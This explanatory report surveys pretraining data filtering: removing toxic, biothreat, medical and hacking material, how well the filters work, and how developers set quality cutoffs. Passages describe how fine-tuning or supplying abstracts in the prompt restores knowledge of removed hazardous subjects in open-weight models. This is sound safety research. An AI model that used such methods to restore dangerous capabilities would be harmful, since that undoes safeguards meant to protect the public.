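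A model can be exposed to toxicity without having abusive text spread throughout its corpus. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, definitely toxic sentences made up less than 1% of the last 4 billion tokens. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests adding text about safety at the end of pretraining. On one benchmark, the later erosion of refusals was 35.7 with this text, compared with 51.2 with ordinary web text. A single pass through 219 million tokens worked as well on that benchmark as repeating them to reach 500 million. A developer could therefore filter most of the corpus and add selected examples or explanations later.

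The best amount of abusive text to include is uncertain. With steering, Li and colleagues got the least toxic output at 10% 4chan data, and beyond that correction became harder again. With preference training, 10% and 15% gave similar results. Both percentages are far above the share of toxic documents in C4, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether to remove the last few abusive pages from an otherwise clean corpus.

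Nor do these experiments show what happens in large models, because none of the language models trained from scratch had more than 1.7 billion parameters. The overlap argument suggests that size could reduce the benefit of added abuse. For N directions in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) · M))

With 12 directions, this minimum is 0.43 in four dimensions and 0.21 in eight. A larger network has more room to keep a rare concept separate, though training may not use it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing medical text was more effective in larger models, which could still learn suitable behaviour on medical questions afterwards. But that filter removed specialised facts, which are harder for a model to assemble from everyday words than insults are.

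## What models know after a subject is removed

A model may still have some ability in virology after a filter removes all virology from its training corpus. It may guess well on exams, work some of the subject out from general biology, or understand a virology paper that a user puts in the prompt. To measure the remaining ability, researchers train models with and without a subject and test both on it.

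O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with the last 50 billion drawn from a mix that included extra scientific papers and instructions. Their strong filter used only a list of about 6,000 keywords, and removed 8.4% of documents from the main corpus and 9.4% from the final mix. Their weak filter added a classifier as a second step in the final mix, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. Another version used both the keyword list and the classifier throughout.

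The main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions, almost a third, that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model saw no options, and the researchers counted the answer to which it gave the highest probability. The table shows percentages correct:

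| Main corpus | Final mix | Biothreat test, options shown | Biothreat test, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| List | List (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

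With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did little better than chance. With the options shown, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Some of the remaining lead may come from ruling out implausible answers. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the filtered models' low scores don't seem to come from inexperience with exams.

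Filtering hardly reduced general knowledge. The weak filter's higher average is probably noise, because it comes mostly from LAMBADA, and another result in the paper puts the unfiltered model almost five points higher on that benchmark.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, erasing a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose, and the result comes from one of several thresholds they tried, so it may somewhat overstate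 how well filtering works.

### Precision and recall

Two figures describe how well a subject filter works at a given threshold. Recall is the share of the subject's documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that really are about the subject. A stricter cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision. They are related by

precision = (subject's share of the corpus × recall) / share of the corpus removed

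In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% or 58%, depending on the test set. But more than a third of the test documents were about the subject, a far higher share than on the web. On the main corpus, the list and a classifier with a cutoff of one half together removed only 0.94% of documents. The list alone flagged 8.4%. If the subject makes up about 1% of the corpus, the list's real precision was about 12% (1% × 98% / 8.4%), and roughly seven out of eight documents it flagged would have been about something else. The filter also missed 2% of the relevant documents, so about 80,000 of them would have stayed in the corpus of 410 million.

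Since such wasteful filtering barely affected general test scores, O'Brien and colleagues came to think that removing too little was a more common problem than removing too much. Their low threshold fits this view. In the final mix, the weak filter removed a document flagged by the list if the classifier gave any part of it a probability above about 1%. A 50% threshold would have removed 2.0% of documents instead of 5.0%. The weak filter also replaced the removed documents with others that contained listed terms but passed the classifier, to keep up the share of science.

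A classifier that does well on a test set may still filter a corpus poorly. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The best, a large model given written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model had 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. The combined filter did worse than the small classifier alone, and WMDP scores rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ too much from the model-written test documents.

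### Removing words instead of documents

Low precision comes partly from judging whole documents, since a filter must either keep a stray sentence on the subject or discard the article around it. A model can learn something about the subject from the sentences that are kept. GPT-2 was trained on English documents with occasional scraps of French, yet researchers could get some basic French out of it.

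In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford compared document filters with filters that remove individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as a related subject that the model should still know. To label training examples for a token classifier, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe, such as "references to health". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They then trained the classifier, which needs much less compute than the autoencoder, on these labels and ran it on the corpus.

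The token filters came in two versions. Loss masking keeps medical words in the context but doesn't train the model to predict them, much as Wang and colleagues did with toxic sentences. Removal doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it also replaces each one with a placeholder.

Loss masking resembles conditioning, but it applies to one prediction at a time. Let k(uv) be the chance that the filter keeps the token v when it follows the beginning u. The ideal model then predicts

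m(v | u) = p(v | u) · k(uv) / Σ p(w | u) · k(uw)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w. A document filter puts the chance that the whole document passes in place of k. Suppose "She was given" continues with "flowers" 60% of the time and "insulin" 40% of the time, and the filter always masks "insulin". The ideal model never predicts "insulin" there, but it can still learn from the ordinary sentences on a hospital's web page, which a document filter might have deleted.

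To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology. Stricter thresholds raised both losses.

The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. The model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th. The second figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the experiment. Compute for these runs grows with roughly the square of model size, so the largest run used only about 870 times as much as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters.

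The other tests also showed a loss of medical knowledge. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, while scores outside medicine and biology showed no noticeable drop. In free-form answers to common health questions, one model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and token filtering did more damage than document filtering.

### How label errors change the best cutoff

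When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. This could be because raising the share of medical text that a filter misses from 1% to 5% gives the model five times as much of it to read, whereas going from 30% to 34% adds only about an eighth.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate with a stricter cutoff, but at a price. Suppose documents on the subject and other documents both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a better classifier puts the two averages further apart:

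| Distance between averages | Other text removed at 99% recall | Recall when 5% of other text is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 99% |
| 3 | 25% | 91% |
| 2 | 63% | 64% |

If the distance falls from 4 to 3 and the developer still removes only 5% of other text, nine times as much of the subject gets through the filter. To restore 99% recall, the developer has to remove a quarter of the other text.

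Rathi and Radford argue that aggressive filtering can be worthwhile for large models. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted subject and much of the harmless text, but a large model can learn a harmless subject from what is left. In their experiments, the trade-off between medical and other text improved with model size under aggressive filtering. But the models had at most 521 million parameters, and aggressive filters made all of them worse at ordinary text.

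Better labels may be easier to get for tokens than for documents. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did almost as well as one trained on labels for single tokens. Rathi and Radford found that a large token classifier trained on a small one's labels outperformed the small one, while large document classifiers trained the same way did worse than the small ones that labeled their data.

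### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model trained without text on a dangerous subject may still make up answers about it, and a developer would usually prefer it to decline. Rathi and Radford studied whether filtered models can learn to decline. They fine-tuned chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer general requests, then tested the models on new examples of both.

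The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

This seems to conflict with the finding that removing toxic text makes toxicity harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford explain that a model can refuse medical questions just by detecting words it never learned to predict. Insults are made of words the model has also seen in harmless text, so unfamiliarity is little help in recognising them. Their explanation fits the better result for removal, since removal hides medical words completely while loss masking lets the model use them as context. It doesn't explain why document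 filtering did so badly. Stray medical sentences in the remaining pages may make unfamiliar text harder to tell from familiar text.

The same explanation predicts that a filtered model will have trouble with distinctions within the missing subject, because everything in it is unfamiliar. To check, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. These could separate medical from other text nearly as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, particularly at larger sizes. They did worse at separating papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. A developer who removes all of medicine could therefore teach a model to refuse medical questions in general, but might struggle to make it discuss migraine while refusing questions about infections.

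O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. A tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require precise facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text. They offer this distinction as a speculative way to reconcile their results with those for toxic text, and their experiments did not test it.

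### Teaching the subject back

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, using 305 million tokens in total. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, was much less durable than filtering. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it, but did not teach the filtered models anything about biological threats.

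How much protection this gives depends on whether computing power or good data is scarce. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, assuming a suitable dataset is available. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle, and mention that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. They acknowledge that little is known about how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

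### Training against the removed documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by using the kind of documents that a filter removes. They had a language model rewrite papers on biological threats with false information, then added the results to the final training mix. This showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the biothreat test. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

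Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* uses the removed documents unchanged but reverses the training objective. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, it takes one step that makes text from the most medical quarter of the removed documents less probable. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a subject, to the document-filtered model. The next table shows how many million tokens of medical papers it takes to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

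| Method | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, *DETER* required 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering and 9 times as much as token filtering. Its loss on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The increase was larger on biology text, but smaller than with token filtering or unlearning at that size.

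The 0.10 million tokens that undid document filtering are only about as long as a novel, and even 2.09 million tokens are just 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. Part of the quick recovery may be due to style, because the filtered models were fine-tuned on medical papers, while the unfiltered model was trained on general educational web pages. Loss on the answers to medical questions measures knowledge better. By that measure, *DETER* stayed ahead of document filtering throughout fine-tuning, but by the end it was no better than token filtering at the two largest sizes. The 20-fold figure therefore overstates *DETER*'s advantage over the best filter.

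The method also makes classification errors more harmful. If a classifier mistakes a biology article for a medical one, an ordinary filter only removes the article, but *DETER* may train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi didn't vary the quality of the classifier, so the size of this problem is unknown. They also didn't combine their method with token filtering, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

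### Information in the prompt

A model may still be able to answer questions about a removed subject if the prompt supplies the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on biological threats. Without the abstracts, a filtered model scored near chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract, so the result doesn't show that the model could do expert work in the subject.

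Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defence the researchers tested. In 2025, the researchers still thought that search tools would add little to the danger, because a person could use the same tools without a model. O'Brien (2026), the project's lead researcher, has since changed position and considers filtering alone insufficient for models with public weights. AI agents now help even people who are already skilled a great deal, as O'Brien has found with programming. O'Brien worries that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering.

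A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage if the model stays on its developer's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give trusted scientists access to a database on the missing subject and withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another way to serve both groups. During training, text on each sensitive subject updates only a separate set of neurons, which the developer can later delete or keep. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a subject's neurons worked about as well as filtering out its text. One training run with four subjects produced all 16 combinations of deleted and kept subjects, while filtering would require a new model for each combination.

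### Working it out from related subjects

A reader of O'Brien's original announcement objected that a capable model might work out the removed facts from general principles. Preventing that would mean removing the principles too, or weakening the model's reasoning. Filtering experiments on small language models can't settle the question, because small models reason poorly and the classifier always misses some text on the subject.

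Protein models learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. They allow a cleaner test because a reference database records which sequences come from viruses, so a filter doesn't have to rely on a classifier's predictions. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested how well they ranked the effects of mutations.

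On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved with size as much as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins, they improved 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), even though this filter had removed every protein listed as viral. Some of this improvement may come from closely related proteins in other organisms, which stayed in the data. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins still widened with size.

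## How developers set cutoffs in practice

Developers have published a good deal about the quality cutoffs they use for full-size models, but very little about their cutoffs for dangerous subjects. The newest quality recipes tend to use several levels instead of a single cutoff. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese project, describes sampling web text of high, medium and low educational value with weights of 4, 1 and 0. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes setting a separate threshold for each subject area and raising it in the second stage of training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes taking the existing quality tiers from Nemotron-CC, an open corpus built by Nvidia, and choosing how many times to use each.

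| Corpus or model | Score | Rule | Share kept | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's Common Crawl text | Resemblance to curated text | Random threshold | 1.3% of compressed bytes, after removing duplicates too | Match the scores of WebText |
| Dolma's web text | Toxicity probability | Remove above 0.4 | About 93% to 95% of the text | Keep enough tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational value, 0 to 5 | At least 3 | 8% of FineWeb's tokens | Best balance across benchmarks |
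| DCLM-Baseline | Resemblance to instructions and popular explanations | Top 10% | 10% of documents left by earlier steps, 1.6% of raw tokens | Best results in test runs |
| Nemotron-CC | Highest of three classifiers' scores | Five tiers | No single cutoff | Strict filters leave too little text for long runs |
| *Gaperon*, strict English set | General quality | Top 10% | 10% of deduplicated documents, 14% of their tokens | Strong results in test runs |
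| LLM-jp-4 | Educational value | Weights of 4, 1 and 0 | All but the lowest subset | Balance quality and variety |
| A.X K2 | Educational value, later also difficulty | One threshold per subject | Varies by subject and stage | Tighter compute budget |
| German-English model | Nemotron-CC's tiers | Repeat the best, drop the medium tier | Varies by tier | Increase the contribution of the best text |
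| Reflection AI's Beam, English web text | Quality tier | Top nine tiers | 9 of 20 tiers | Long run, preference for breadth |

### One corpus, several percentages

The DCLM-Baseline classifier keeps the top tenth of the documents left after rule-based filtering and deduplication. The finished corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the 240 trillion in the raw pool. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* rounds this to about 1%, but its rerun of the pipeline on a small random sample kept 2.1% of tokens. The higher figure may be due to a small sample containing fewer duplicates.

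The share of text kept in *Gaperon* also depends on which collection it is measured against. The top 10% of its English documents hold 651 billion of 4.7 trillion tokens, or 14%, so they are longer than average. But removing near copies had already discarded 80% of the text, so these documents make up only about 2.7% of the collection before that step.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3's developers started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and had 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, after filtering. The 570 gigabytes are probably compressed too, since they work out to 1.4 bytes per token and ordinary English needs around four. Removing duplicates shrank OpenAI's datasets by an average of 10%, which suggests that the classifier alone kept about 1.4% of the text.

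Developers usually apply quality cutoffs after much cruder filters. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents and removed 78.5% of them using rules and an English filter.

### How developers choose the number

Many developers train small models on differently filtered text and compare the models' benchmark scores. To choose its English data, the *Gaperon* team trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each: unfiltered text, everything its classifier labelled "high" (40% of tokens), the top 10%, and FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on the top 10% and on FineWeb-Edu did best, and the team used both datasets.

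The largest Gaperon model has 24 billion parameters and was trained on at least 2 trillion tokens, which took at least 640 times as much compute as one of these tests. Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of the data to keep grows with roughly the fourth root of compute. If that held here, the best share for the large model would be about five times that for the test models. This is only a rough guide because their filter used a different score.

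The tests for LLM-jp-4 were much larger. Each used a model with 7.7 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. The team started from a mixture that was 97.3% unfiltered web text and tried different weights for each part.

*MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small models, describes a test that takes less compute. The developers took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on 10 billion more, 30% of them from the candidate text. This took about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. But the test uses only 3 billion tokens of candidate text, too few to show how much repetition would hurt a full-sized run.

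A developer who needs a certain number of tokens may also have to accept a looser cutoff. The developers of Dolma tried two toxicity cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.0004 removed roughly 30% to 35% of the text and generally gave better benchmark results than a cutoff of 0.4, which removed 5.5% to 7.3%. They chose 0.4 anyway because they needed the text. For GPT-3, OpenAI's filter left 410 billion tokens of Common Crawl and training used only 44% of them, so OpenAI could have used a stricter filter.

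Developers sometimes set the rule by hand after inspecting the text. OpenAI did this when it removed passages from GPT-3's training data that overlapped with its tests. At first it deleted a whole document for one shared run of 13 words, but this penalised books too heavily. It then ignored runs that appeared in more than ten training documents, because inspection showed that most were common phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made the filter miss some overlaps, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

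*MiniCPM4* describes leaving its classifier's cutoff at the default of 0.5 to avoid tuning it. But how strict that cutoff is depends on the ratio of ordinary to good text in the classifier's training set. An ideal classifier keeps documents that are at least as common in the good set as in the ordinary set if the two are the same size, and at least three times as common if the ordinary set is three times as large. The MiniCPM4 team adjusted this ratio as it improved the classifier.

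The score's scale can also limit the choice of cutoff. Lowering FineWeb-Edu's cutoff from 3 to 2 increases the corpus from 1.3 trillion to 5.4 trillion tokens. The pipeline rounds scores to whole numbers, so no cutoff gives a corpus size in between.

### Why benchmark tests favour benchmark-like text

If a developer tries several filters and keeps the one with the highest benchmark score, the choice rewards any text that helps with those benchmarks, including text that helps with little else. The MiniCPM4 team compared models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu on nine English tests:

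| Test | Change from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +10.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | +9.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +3.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | +3.0 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | −0.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | −0.7 |
| SIQA (social situations) | −0.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | −1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | −2.8 |

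The average rises by 2.3 points, but by only 0.05 without the two ARC tests. The gain is largest on the tests closest to the school-level text that the classifier selects.

The MiniCPM4 team's own filter raised scores on the seven other tests by an average of 1.5 points. But the team also used benchmarks to build it. They first selected example texts that raised a model's scores, then trained the classifier to find similar text, then checked its selections in the same way. The examples included both sources in DCLM's reference set. Each step can make the corpus more like the tests in form, even if no one copies a test question.

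Even a team that wants to avoid choosing data to suit benchmarks may find it difficult. *Gaperon*'s classifier scores general quality because its developers considered educational filters too specialised for benchmarks. They then chose between datasets by their average score on five benchmarks, two of which were the ARC tests.

A later experiment in *Gaperon* continued training the models on a mixture that included benchmark test sets. Scores rose to a competitive level, including on benchmarks left out of the mixture, while the quality of the models' writing fell moderately. Deliberately training on test sets is far more extreme than applying a quality filter, but the rise on the omitted benchmarks suggests that training on test-like text also improves scores on other tests.

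### From one cutoff to tiers, copies and rewriting

Nemotron-CC's developers objected that filters like those of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of the text, which leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. They scored each document with three classifiers and used the highest score. A page that one classifier underrates can therefore still score high, but a single classifier's error can also give a bad page a high score. They sorted the documents into 20 levels by score, then grouped the levels into five tiers according to how well models trained on them performed.

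When a corpus is divided into quality tiers, developers can choose a cutoff when they train a model. The developers of the German-English model excluded Nemotron-CC's medium tier and used several copies of its best tier, but another developer could include the medium tier once. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, describes a corpus that includes educational and toxicity scores for its documents, so users can also choose their own thresholds.

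With weights of 4, 1 and 0, a top tier holding 10% of a corpus and a medium tier holding 40% would each supply half of the training text. Reflection AI uses a gentler curve, which includes about two copies of each document in its best tiers and averages about 1.5 copies across everything kept. A.X K2's developers kept ordinary thresholds but changed what they measured. In the first stage, they scored educational value within 26 general topics. Later, they also scored difficulty and sorted documents into 14 academic and professional fields.

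Rewriting adds documents that were never on the web, which no cutoff or weight can do. The resulting corpus no longer follows the original distribution conditioned on an acceptable score, and the 1/Z limit on how much a kind of text can grow doesn't apply to the new documents. About 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. The German-English model's developers repeated rewritten pages along with the best original ones, and also used question-and-answer versions and translations.

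Developers can also use a score to choose which pages to rewrite. In the standard experiment in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), the researchers rewrite pages that score 4 or 5 on FineWeb-Edu's scale and train on equal amounts of rewritten and original text. They also rewrite pages that score 0 or 1 to measure how much the quality of the original matters.

These documents show a clear shift among developers who publish their recipes. They can't show how common it is among those who don't.

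### What developers disclose about dangerous material

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024) lists material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the content that the company filters from training data. Its model card for gpt-oss (2025), two open-weight models, describes reusing those filters, with particular attention to hazardous biological knowledge. Neither document gives a cutoff, the share of text removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model.

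Anthropic has disclosed more in its research than in its product documents. Chen and colleagues published the accuracy of their classifiers and the effect of filtering on tests of weapons knowledge. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) mentions only deduplication and classification as examples of how the company cleans its training data.

Developers who release a model's weights may still describe their filtering without giving cutoffs. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, describes two rounds of filtering to remove low-quality text and an extra 250 billion tokens of science and technical text, but gives no cutoffs in its description of the pipeline.

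A developer has some reason to keep a list of dangerous terms private, since the list could help someone find the information. That concern applies much less to the share of documents removed or the filter's precision and recall. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether "we filter weapons material" means the developer removed a few thousand documents or a tenth of the corpus.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

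Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed material related to cyberattacks before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company wanted to avoid advancing the state of the art in hacking.

Andreas Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security content in the general text used for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed security material from both but kept general coding tasks.

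The test covered recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

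Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, but the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test might have shown a wider gap, because both versions could solve most of these tasks. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rates for a single attempt would be about 54% and 43%.

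The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro measures only the combined effect of both removals, so the filtered text may have contributed most of the 9.5 points or almost none. Separating the two effects would take two more versions, each with the material removed from only one stage.

The comparison also doesn't explain why so much ability remained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training, so anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was already there. The filters may also have missed relevant material. Or the model may need little text about hacking, because finding a flaw and writing an exploit draw heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot deliberately kept. In that case, even a perfect filter for security text would have a limited effect, unlike a filter for biological facts that appear in only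 a few papers.
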